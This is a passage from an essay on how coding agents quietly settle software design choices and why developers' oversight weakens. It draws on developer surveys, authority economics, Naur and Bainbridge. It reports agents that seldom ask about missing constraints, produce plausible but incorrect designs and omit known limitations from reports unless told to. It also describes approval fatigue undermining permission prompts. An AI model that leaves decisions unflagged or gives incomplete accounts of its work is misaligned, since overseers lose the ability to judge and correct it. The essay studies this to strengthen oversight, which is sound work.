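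A request can have gaps even when it seems exact. Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a C function that adds one to an integer into Python. All three wrote the obvious translation, and none noticed that it behaves differently when the result exceeds the maximum size of a C integer. C doesn't define what happens in that case, while a Python integer just gets bigger. A model released since may well notice, but nobody can translate the function exactly without knowing what the original programmer expected to happen at that limit, and the code doesn't record it.

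Compilers have bugs too. In *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, Eline (2026) points out that nobody has formally verified the major ones, which would mean proving mathematically that they translate code correctly. A testing tool called CSmith found many errors in how C compilers optimise code, though none in the verified optimiser of the CompCert compiler. Eline emphasises that engineers can trace a reported bug to particular lines of the compiler, fix them, and add a test to keep the bug from returning. Nobody can yet trace an agent's bad choice to particular numbers inside a language model and correct them in the same way.

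*LLM-as-Compiler Is a Metaphor Your Codebase Can't Survive* (2026) adds that models lack the stability of compilers. Standards bodies and test suites control changes to a compiler, but a provider can change its model at any time, and the same prompt may produce differently structured code three months later. This is a serious problem for a team that plans to keep its prompts and regenerate the code from them. It matters much less to a team that keeps the code, because the code will stay the same until somebody edits it.

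Libraries are a closer match for agents, since the choices hidden in a library can shape a whole system and its documentation is often incomplete. But a developer who adopts a library can read what it is supposed to do, stay on a version that works, and find out how well it has worked for other people. Weighing those things takes engineering judgement, even if the developer never reads the library's code. An email feature written by an agent has no other users to learn from, and often no documentation except what the agent wrote.

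A developer could leave fewer questions to the agent by writing more precise requests, but a request precise enough to settle every question would be a program. As a middle option, a team can specify the behaviour it cares about with tests and automatic checks, and let the agent decide everything else.

### How much do developers examine?

Premise 2 is a claim about what developers do, and two research teams have studied that, about a year apart.

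Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues studied developers with at least three years of professional experience for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). They watched 13 developers use agents on their own tasks for 45 minutes each, then interviewed each of them for half an hour. They also analysed survey answers from 99 others found through AI-related projects on GitHub.

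Eleven of the 13 were doing design work, and all 11 kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft from the agent, and one had the agent polish an existing plan. Two of the 11 worked from plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change the agent made, and all nine were working in areas they knew well. Three others, working in unfamiliar areas, let the agent lead the implementation and didn't necessarily read its code, although they watched its decisions closely and checked how the program behaved. The last one wrote the code without the agent.

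In the survey, 50 of the 99 respondents mentioned driving the requirements and design themselves, although they weren't asked about control. The other 49 may have done the same and not mentioned it. Huang and colleagues also counted which tasks respondents considered suitable for agents. Following a well-defined plan was rated suitable 28 times and unsuitable twice, while high-level planning, including architecture, was rated suitable 13 times and unsuitable 23 times. Several respondents who used agents for planning described a conversation in which they made the final decisions themselves, and no respondent thought an agent could replace human decision-making.

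This is good evidence that experienced developers can use agents without accepting unseen work. It is weaker evidence of how they normally work, because people may well review more carefully when researchers are watching, and one 45-minute session can't show what they do several weeks into a project.

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). They recruited through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly to have answered carefully. Half of the remaining respondents used agents daily. The survey required no minimum experience, and the largest group had been programming for three to five years.

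About half of them, 52%, said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced. Half also agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. The two groups presumably overlap, since a developer can review most code carefully and still approve some without fully understanding it. And 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

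Neither study measured whether developers examine the reasons for an architectural choice, which premise 2 depends on. The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that 53% of respondents focused on understanding the approach behind a change when they reviewed it, while 56% inspected the edited lines. Developers can see from the edited lines that the shop now has a queue, but not that the agent considered a direct call, or whether it considered anything else.

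Some of an agent's work never appears in the code. An agent may ask permission to delete files, read passwords or change the settings of a live system, and the developer has to decide before seeing the effect. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% for careful reviewers and 67% for everyone else, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some of these approvals are sensible, because many actions are routine. But a developer who reads every line of an agent's code may still be accepting its other work unseen.

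Developers also choose not to delegate some tasks. Asked why, 59% said that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, 51% that they wanted to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38% that guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself. The first and last reasons concern convenience and will apply to fewer tasks as agents improve. Better agents won't remove the second reason, because these developers keep some work to protect knowledge that, according to premise 4, they won't get from managing. But as agents improve, developers will give up more time by working alone.

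The two studies don't show that developers became less careful between 2025 and 2026. In the 2025 observational study of 13 experienced developers, most of them doing familiar work, 69% (nine of 13) reviewed every change. In the 2026 survey of 203 people, many of them less experienced, 52% said they reviewed most or all of the code. The questions differed too. A decline would be unsurprising, given how much more code agents now write, and Huang and colleagues expected better agents to reduce the need for line-by-line review. Measuring a decline would require asking similar developers the same questions in both years.

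Both studies suggest that developers keep more control over planning than over most other work. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy people gave agents in 11 activities, from close supervision to independent work. Planning came last, with 34% of respondents giving agents a high degree of autonomy, compared with 53% for testing. Respondents also stepped in mostly over the direction of the work: 65% did so because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command.

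Yet the type of activity accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how much autonomy people gave agents, while differences between developers accounted for about 28%. Neither explained the rest. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more in practice than the stakes of the task, and that many agents encourage this by setting permissions for a whole session at once. If so, whether anyone examined the shop's queue probably depends more on which developer picked up the task than on whether it involved architecture.

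## Who decides when an agent proposes the design

The agent needed a way to send the email, so it chose a queue for the shop and wrote the code, without a meeting, a design document or a question to the developer. In *Architecture Without Architects*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that coding agents now make many software architecture decisions this way, within seconds, and that almost nobody reviews the results as architecture. They describe five mechanisms by which this happens, based on a survey of six coding tools.

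### Five mechanisms

Switching language models can change a program's design, because different models build the same feature differently, though the developer probably thinks of it as changing tools. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, by Amplifying, a company that sells benchmarks to makers of developer tools, reports what Claude Code built when requests named no product. One request was "add caching", which means keeping recent results so the program doesn't have to fetch them again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, and in one case proposed Redis, a separate storage server the team would have to run. The newer Fable 5 wrote its own cache 57% of the time.

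Agents also shape a system by how they divide the work. Claude Code can hand parts of a job to sub-agents that each work on their own files. If one sub-agent gets the order code and another gets the email code, the division between their tasks is likely to become a boundary in the finished software. Developers may not see how the work was divided. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, said you can't really perceive what sub-agents are doing or which instructions they are using.

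When a team hasn't written rules for the agent, the agent falls back on patterns from its training data. *Context Before Code* (Shuvo, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes these patterns in two systems that a small team at Tampere University built with generated code. One system had to keep different projects' data apart, but early versions of the code searched the database without filtering by project, so users might have seen another project's documents. Both systems needed to run slow jobs in the background, but the generated code at first ran them immediately while the user waited. At the shop, the same pattern would produce a direct call to the mail provider.

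Scaffolding, or generating the skeleton of a new project, settles many choices at once. Someone who types "a todo app with auth" gets a database, a login system and a hosting arrangement. Three popular app builders (Bolt.new, Lovable and v0) all start from the same set of web technologies. In *How AI coding agents choose your stack*, Ong attributes these preferences to a mixture of training data, the surrounding environment, vendors' influence and the user's own settings, rather than to the hidden instructions that Ong says developers tend to blame.

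In the last mechanism, the team's choice of coding tool determined how its software would connect to other services. Tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to find and call outside services, produce software that connects through the same standard. Older tools wrote each connection directly into the code, which tied the software to the platform that had generated it.

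Konrad and colleagues classify these mechanisms but don't measure how often each one operates, and some of them are older than coding agents. A developer who started from a project template in 2015 also accepted a database that someone else had chosen. Their claim that agents' decisions leave no record is too strong, at least for newer models. Amplifying found that in about a third of the cases where Fable 5 wrote its own code instead of using a product (53 of 163), it named a product that could replace that code later. For one cache, it explained that storing results in memory suited a program running as a single process, and that the team could switch to Redis once the program ran as several. This explanation gives a technical reason, an alternative and a condition under which the choice would become wrong, though the developer still has to read it.

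### One chatbot, three prompts

To illustrate the mechanisms, Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times, with a different prompt each time and no shared context.

The first prompt was for a chatbot that answers product questions from a list of frequently asked questions. The result had 141 lines of code in two files. The second prompt specified a fixed data format for answers and a check that each answer matched it. The result had 472 lines in four files, including code to retry when an answer failed the check and a fallback if retrying didn't help. The third prompt was for a chatbot that could search a knowledge base, look up an account and pass the customer to a person. The result had 827 lines in six files, including a loop that let the chatbot call those tools up to ten times and a database to track its progress.

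Konrad and colleagues conclude that prompt wording alone produced structurally different systems for the same task. But the prompts also differed in what they asked for, since a chatbot that can look up a customer's account does more than one that answers from a fixed list. The researchers partly concede this when they say that the prompts carried different amounts of architectural expectation and that later studies should use less prescriptive ones. The demonstration was also limited to one run of each prompt, with one coding tool and one model, and they describe it as an illustration rather than experimental proof. It does show that an agent can add a database when a developer lists three things a chatbot should be able to do and never mentions a database.

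Amplifying's data are better evidence of what an agent chooses when the request leaves the choice open. Its researchers gave Claude Code requests in 20 categories in four sample projects, three times each, and collected 810 responses from Fable 5. Of 44 answers about sending email, 23 used a service called Resend and 15 used the agent's own code. There were only 17 answers about background jobs, and they were more scattered. Five used ARQ, a Python queue library, and six used the agent's own code. In 13 of the 20 categories, the most common answer changed with the type of project. Fable 5 and the related model Opus 4.8 agreed 95% of the time on whether to use an outside product, but only 80% of the time on which tool to use. So the kind of queue the shop gets may depend on its website's programming language and on which of two similar models the developer selected, neither of which is related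 to how often the mail provider fails.

### The order email, choice by choice

The developer asked for a feature that emails customers when their order ships. Suppose the agent adds a new in-memory queue for these emails. Its code tries to send each one up to three times within a minute and writes a line to the error log if every attempt fails. It keeps no record of the emails it has sent. The table lists eight of the choices behind that design.

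| Choice | What the agent did | Did the request settle it? | Can a reviewer see it in the code changes? | When the shop finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an email | The order's status becoming "shipped" | Mostly | Yes | An order goes out in two parcels |
| Which mail provider | The existing one | No, but the existing code did | Yes | The provider's limits or prices change |
| Direct call or queue | A queue | No | Yes | The queue's process stops and emails pile up |
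| Where waiting emails sit | In memory | No | Only as a setting, or not at all if it is the library's default | The server restarts with emails waiting |
| How long to keep trying | Three times in a minute | No | Yes, as two numbers | An outage lasts an hour |
| What happens after the last try | A line in the error log | No | Yes | A customer asks where their parcel is |
| How to prevent duplicates | Nothing | No | No | A confirmation from the provider gets lost |
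| Which status changes count | All of them | No | No | Someone re-imports last year's orders |

The request settled one of the eight, and only for orders that fit in one parcel. A careful reviewer could find five in the changed lines, and perhaps a sixth. The other two are omissions, which a reviewer notices only by already knowing what should be there. No line of code shows that the same email can be sent twice, just as no line in the Tampere team's early code showed that users could read other projects' documents.

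Even the choices that are visible in the code don't look like decisions. A reviewer who sees a retry count of three can't tell from the code that the number matters more than the name of the function around it. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should take over code inspection from people, cites research showing that human reviewers concentrate on surface defects and style. It concludes that teams should look after architecture through design documents, decision records and dedicated reviews. One can accept that conclusion without agreeing that agents should take over code inspection.

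Trying out the feature doesn't help much, because one order still produces one email. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which people evaluated an agent's work that contained a silent defect, a fault that nothing draws attention to. Comparatively few found the defect and interpreted it correctly. More experienced programmers tended to do better, but the less experienced ones weren't correspondingly less confident.

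The agent could have asked about any of the open choices. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with missing information, found that they seldom asked for clarification when a constraint was missing. It advises users to state constraints before delegating, which helps only with constraints they have already thought of.

### Formal and real authority

The developer had the right to reject the queue. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over what gets decided. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's directors, but the directors may in practice follow the top executives, who in turn often approve their divisions' projects with little scrutiny. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but is likely to pick something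 worse if the subordinate knows far more and wants roughly the same result.

Their model has a superior and a subordinate choosing one of several projects, or none. At first all the projects look alike, and at least one would do enough harm that neither person would pick blindly. The subordinate investigates and learns what every project is worth with probability *e*, and otherwise learns nothing. The superior investigates separately and succeeds with probability *E*. That leaves three possibilities:

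- The superior is informed, with probability *E*, and picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommends.
- Only the subordinate is informed, with probability (1−*E*)*e*, and the superior approves the subordinate's proposal.
- Neither is informed, with probability (1−*E*)(1−*e*), and they do nothing.

Suppose the superior is a developer and the subordinate is a coding agent, with 40 choices to make in a day. The developer knows enough to judge one choice in ten without relying on the agent's explanation, so *E* = 0.1. The agent has just read the code and knows enough to judge nearly all of them, so *e* = 0.95. These numbers are invented but not outlandish. The agent's proposal prevails with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, which is about 34 of the 40 choices. The developer really decides four, and neither knows enough to judge the remaining two.

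The loss from this depends on how closely the two parties' interests match. Aghion and Tirole write the superior's expected gain as *EB* + (1−*E*)*eαB*, minus a term for the effort she spends investigating. *B* is the value of the project she would choose if informed, and *α* is the fraction of that value she can expect from the project the subordinate prefers. If *α* is 0.8, the developer in the example gets 78% of the best possible value, and raising *E* from 0.1 to 0.5 would bring it to 88%. If *α* is only 0.5, the same increase in *E* would raise the figure from 53% to 74%. Investigating adds less value when the subordinate is better, so the superior in the model does less of it. A developer who stops looking closely at a good agent's designs may be using their time sensibly, though the formula assumes that an informed developer always chooses best.

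Supervising more agents lowers *E*. In the model, investigating a choice gets harder as the superior's total workload grows, so each subordinate gets less attention. As a simplification, suppose each agent makes 40 choices a day and the developer can properly look into 16 in total, however many agents are running.

| Agents | Choices per day | *E* | Chance that the agent's proposal prevails | Choices the agents settle |
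|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 23 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 61 |
| 4 | 160 | 0.1 | 0.855 | 137 |
| 8 | 320 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 289 |

The developer has the same formal authority in every row. Some engineers already routinely run several agents at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one, Kai, who usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when needed, but goes back to approving actions himself when the work touches other teams. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

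There was little sign in the same survey that developers who delegated more also checked more. Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy people gave agents in each of 11 activities with how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, people who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. Those who gave agents more freedom over architecture were more likely to do so for each of the seven types. Some of this may reflect a tendency to choose high or low answers throughout a questionnaire, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if developers delegated designs and then watched the agents more closely.

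Deadlines have a similar effect to overload. In another version of the model, the superior investigates only after receiving a proposal, and the product earns money only until a better one replaces it. The shorter that period, the sooner she approves the proposal without waiting for her investigation to produce an answer.

### Where the model fits badly

Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has private reasons to prefer one project over another, such as better career prospects or less work. A coding agent has no career or other private stake, so *α* has to mean how well its choices fit the project's needs. They can fit badly because the agent lacks information or its training favours a common solution. At the shop, *α* is probably high for the email's wording, since the existing templates show what the shop likes. It is lower for the retry schedule, because the right answer depends on how long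 the provider's outages usually last, which the code doesn't record.

A developer who tells the agent about the outages raises *α* without investigating the design. Written guidance can also raise *α* for every later task. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which an architecture document helped a language model keep to the intended design, but warns that such guidance helps only if it is correct.

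In Aghion and Tirole's original model, subordinates work harder when they expect their superior to overrule them less, so the best-run organisation always keeps its superiors somewhat overloaded. But there is no obvious reason why a coding agent would read the code less thoroughly because the developer rejected its design yesterday. More agents get more work done, but the developer's loss of control doesn't make any of them try harder.

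The model also assumes that an uninformed subordinate admits to being uninformed and recommends doing nothing. Coding agents often produce a design anyway, and 39% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they often got output that was plausible but incorrect. The developer would then approve 36 of the 40 choices, because the two that nobody understood would look just like the other 34.

The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model knows that someone has put a proposal to her. But in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) argue that developers often hand over important design decisions without realising it. The developer who merged the email feature approved a design that can send duplicate emails, but nobody asked whether that was acceptable.

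One variant of the model is closer to how software teams work. The subordinate goes ahead without permission, and the superior can stop the project later. Stopping it causes some loss, so she does it only if letting the project continue would be worse. The later a developer learns of a problem, the less control that knowledge gives them. If the developer learns in the first week that the queue loses emails whenever the server restarts, replacing it might take an afternoon. A year later, when several other features depend on the queue, a developer who fully understands the problem might reasonably leave it alone.

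### Informing the developer before the code exists

The easiest time to raise *E* is therefore before the agent writes anything. A developer can ask for three ways to send the email and what each would do if the provider went down for an hour. Asking for one plan is less useful, because a sound plan doesn't show what it left out. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a discussion among 22 practitioners and researchers at EuroPLoP, a conference on software design. One participant worried that accepting an AI's working solution left an architect blind to many of the other possible solutions. The architect would still deliver a proper solution, the participant said, but would be "just not brilliant anymore".

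Kasibatla and colleagues built a tool, Aporia, that makes the agent ask questions first. In their running example, a programmer wants to control who can see what in software for managing conference papers. An ordinary agent might write a long plan that hides reviewers' names from authors, and the programmer might accept it without noticing that the software could also hide authors' names from reviewers. Aporia turns such choices into yes-or-no questions, with arguments for each answer and links to the relevant code. It keeps the answers in a list that the programmer can edit, and writes tests to check that the finished code matches each one.

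In a study, 14 programmers used both Aporia and an ordinary planning agent to add features to existing software. They understood what the code did more accurately when they used Aporia. The sample is small, and Aporia's questions deal more with a feature's behaviour than with the structure of a system. But answers about behaviour can also help decide the structure. A developer who has no opinion about queues can still say whether warehouse staff should have to wait while an email goes out, and that answer helps decide whether to use a queue.

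The alternatives and arguments still come from the agent, so reading them isn't enough to make the developer independently informed. The developer also has to add information the agent lacks, such as the provider's record of outages, or run an experiment, such as cutting off the provider in a test copy of the shop.

A decision record preserves what the developer learned. It is a short text file, kept with the code, that states a decision, the reasons for it and its expected consequences. The shop's record would give the reasons for the queue and might add that the team should reconsider it if the shop changes provider. The EuroPLoP participants described drafting these records as one of the most common and least controversial uses of AI in architecture. They also valued the records as a memory for agents, which otherwise start each session with no information about earlier decisions. An inaccurate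 record would therefore mislead agents as well as people.

Agents readily supply such explanations but often have to be asked. Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, ran two Claude models 64 times on ten small tasks in a program of about 600 lines. The models never stated the known limitations of their work when given an ordinary request, but did so in 80% of runs when the instructions required it. None of the first 60 runs included a section on remaining risks, but all four runs whose instructions demanded one did. The extra instructions made the runs take 38% longer and didn't make the code more correct, since every run passed the hidden tests. Reviewers rated the evidence in the reports more highly, but the reviewers were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models that had done the work. Konrad and colleagues would like agents to state the consequences before writing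 code, for example that a fixed answer format will add about 330 lines and two new ways for the system to fail.

If an agent writes a record and nobody reads it, *E* does not change. The EuroPLoP group was happy to let AI draft the text but insisted that people supply the judgement behind it.

Teams can also reserve certain choices for people. *E* is an average, and a developer who can examine only 16 of 160 choices does better to pick them than to leave them to chance. Shuvo and colleagues call such reserved areas "non-delegation zones", and theirs included keeping customers' data apart, controlling access, and deciding which work runs in the background. The EuroPLoP participants agreed on a general criterion they called criticality, which combines how uncertain a decision is with the effort needed to change it. By that criterion, the shop's developer should keep the choice of a queue and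 the handling of duplicates, and can leave the email template to the agent.

Reserving a choice for people works only if the agent stops when it reaches that choice. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were ambiguous. One EuroPLoP participant's organisation keeps its architectural rules in a document that only people may edit. Teams can enforce such rules with automatic checks.

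### Fly-by approval

People don't necessarily think more about decisions when agents ask them to confirm more often. Van Heesch and colleagues use the term "fly-by approval" for what happens when agents ask so often that people agree without considering the question, as they do with cookie banners. Anthropic calls the same problem approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to run commands and take other actions. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high rate partly reflects correct decisions. Anthropic therefore had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding exercise that included, partway through, a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session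 and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Still, the drop over a session is what one would expect if people were approving requests without examining them closely.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. Claude presents plans less often than it asks for permission, and a plan concerns what the developer is trying to build. The rejection rate is encouraging for anyone who wants developers to consider designs, as long as the questions stay few. In early trials of Aporia, Kasibatla and colleagues found that too many questions at once overwhelmed people, so they settled on showing five at a time. A developer who had to approve all 40 of the day's choices one by one would probably soon approve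 them the way people approve commands.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. It screens for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the developer's own systems. Adding a queue to the shop's code is none of these, so the agent would normally carry on, and the developer's first chance to notice the queue would be in the pull request.

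## Understanding of the system and how it is lost

A developer who first sees the queue in a pull request can still learn how it works by reading the code, but understanding a system takes more than knowing how its code works. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge in the programmers' heads, which he called their "theory" of the program, and that the program text and its documents are secondary.

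### What the programmer's theory contains

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur thought a programmer's theory of a program went beyond its documentation in three areas.

The programmer can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with. At the online shop, that means knowing which warehouse event the status "shipped" stands for, and what the software deliberately ignores. The programmer can also explain why each part is the way it is, and can see how a requested change resembles what the program already does. If the shop starts sending some orders in two parcels, somebody has to decide whether a second parcel is more like a new order or a correction to the original one.

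Naur thought no document could fully convey this last ability. People recognise faces and tunes without being able to state the criteria they use, and he believed programmers recognise similar problems in the same way. Someone can memorise Newton's laws without being able to see that they apply to both a pendulum and a planet.

His main example was a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code and extensive written design discussions, and could ask the original programmers for advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler. The original programmers spotted the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler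 without their help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

A few cases from the experience of Naur and people he knew can't establish that documents could never be enough. The documentation had discussed the neglected facilities at length, but the second group had difficulty recognising when they were relevant. Naur thought documents couldn't convey that ability.

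Naur says a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep producing useful results for years, and its death becomes visible only when somebody needs a change that nobody can make intelligently. He thought new programmers could acquire the theory by working closely with people who had it, much as people learn a musical instrument. He called reviving a program from its documents alone "strictly impossible", and advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

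A coding agent starts each session in roughly the second group's position. If it proposes an awkward addition, the developer has to notice. The compiler's original programmers were able to notice such additions because they had designed the compiler.

### Can a developer form the theory by directing the work?

Naur counted both design and implementation as programming, so his account doesn't require the programmer to type the code. Graham Dumpleton presumably has a good theory of the library he designed, although an AI assistant wrote every line. The developer who asked for shipping emails has part of a theory, because they know the shop. But they can't say why the emails go through a queue, because they never considered it.

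They also have nothing to compare the queue with. Naur pointed out that when programmers call a program simple or well structured, they are comparing it with other programs that would behave the same way, which exist only as possibilities in the programmers' minds. A developer who never thought of a direct call can see that the queue works and that its code is tidy, but can't tell whether it is more complicated than the shop needs.

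*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them. In the study, 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of five lines or fewer, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it, apart from snippets in the questions. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help.

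The agent group finished the first task faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, conventionally a large effect in psychology. The agent group did at most slightly better at adding features, and that was because its members started from better code. After adjusting for that difference, the chatbot group did better.

Students who reviewed the agent's edits still scored below the chatbot group's average on the questions. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically, but the seven had known more about web programming to begin with, and both groups are very small.

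Half of the questions tested whether students remembered what was in their code, but a developer can understand a system well without remembering which functions it contains. The agent group did clearly worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was the type closest to Naur's theory, which asked how the page would change if a piece of code changed. There were too few questions of each type for this to be good evidence that the agent group understood changes equally well, but it is a reason not to treat the overall score as a measure of Naur's theory. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026, though it isn't obvious that users would learn more from the work with a better model.

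### Cognitive debt

Cognitive debt is the growing gap between what a system does and what the people responsible for it understand. Van Heesch and colleagues say it builds up when people accept AI-assisted decisions without fully engaging with them. Other researchers use the term differently, to mean reduced brain activity in people writing with AI.

Technical debt is in the code and cognitive debt is in the team, so a team can have one without the other. For example, an agent might reduce the technical debt in the shop's email code by removing duplicated functions and improving the names. If nobody follows what it did, the developers will understand the code less well than before.

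Some cognitive debt is worth having. A participant in van Heesch and colleagues' discussion was willing to accept things they didn't fully understand if they could estimate that a mistake would do limited damage. That condition is hard to apply to the queue, because a developer who doesn't understand the queue may not know how far its failures could spread.

A developer can clear cognitive debt by studying the system. But delegation might also cause them to lose a skill, such as tracing a fault through several programs, or prevent a beginner from ever acquiring it. They would still lack that skill in their next job, and studying the current system's code wouldn't be enough to build it.

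### Skills that fade without use

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described in *Ironies of Automation* how skills fade in industrial control rooms where a computer normally controls the process and a human operator watches it, ready to take over if something goes wrong. Designers introduce the computer because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

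Physical skills get worse when people don't use them. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has spent a long time only watching may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge also gets harder to retrieve when people rarely use it. Yet the operator usually has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than normal operation.

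Operators also need a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from a computer lacks this picture and must act on very little information. A developer is in a similar position when an agent has made all the recent changes and an alert wakes them at night because emails have stopped going out.

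Watching is hard too, because even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens. Managers sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The experiments on fly-by approval suggest that people can also approve an agent's requests one after another without noticing what they are approving.

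Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants depended on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators couldn't be expected to have those skills. The developers who review agents' code most confidently in 2026 mostly learned to program before agents existed.

The analogy has limits. A chemical plant operator may have only minutes to respond, while a developer can often restore the previous version of the software and investigate the next day. Agents can also help with the investigation, whereas Bainbridge's operator took over because the automation had failed. Her argument applies best to the faults that agents can't fix, which are likely to become rarer and harder as agents improve. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators, who get the least practice.

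She recommended regular practice, either by running the plant by hand for a short time each shift or by using a simulator. Some developers already do something similar. One of van Heesch and colleagues' participants did certain tasks without AI for fear of losing the skills, and because they enjoyed the work. Another saw no reason to do something "that the thing can do itself", and the group never settled the disagreement.

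### Skills never acquired

The best-known experiment on whether people learn less when AI helps them program is reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The 52 participants had all used Python for at least a year. Most were professional or freelance developers, and more than half had coded for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once.

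Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the participants an AI assistant and asked everyone to complete two small tasks with Trio as fast as they could, within 35 minutes. The assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o. It could see the participant's code and write complete solutions, but it couldn't edit files itself. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, on reading code and on finding errors.

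InfoQ (2026) reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The difference is 17 percentage points, which Shen and Tamkin call 17%, but in relative terms the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations, and if AI had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily have been chance.

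The largest gap was in the questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think much of their learning came from this. The result is a problem for anyone relying on people to supervise agents, since finding errors is a large part of supervision. Anthropic says that people will still need the skills to catch errors and guide what AI produces. The company sells coding agents, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the harm.

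Scores varied a great deal with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
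| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no AI, so using an assistant doesn't have to prevent learning. But people weren't assigned to these patterns, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better at learning, and the highest score comes from two people. The random assignment supports the overall difference between people with and without AI, but the table only suggests possible explanations for it.

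The quiz also came right after about half an hour of work, so the trial can't show whether the gap would grow or disappear over months on a real project. Shen and Tamkin expect an agent to do more harm than the chat window they used, because people using an agent need to think less about what to ask. The experiment by Balepur and colleagues fits that expectation, although it measured students' knowledge of their own code rather than of a new library.

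Later studies support the idea that how people use AI matters. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before and after a stage in which they could ask AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Practice patterns that suggested AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite competitions. The best programmers may use AI to add to their practice while others use it to replace practice, but the study was observational, so other differences between the groups could explain the result.

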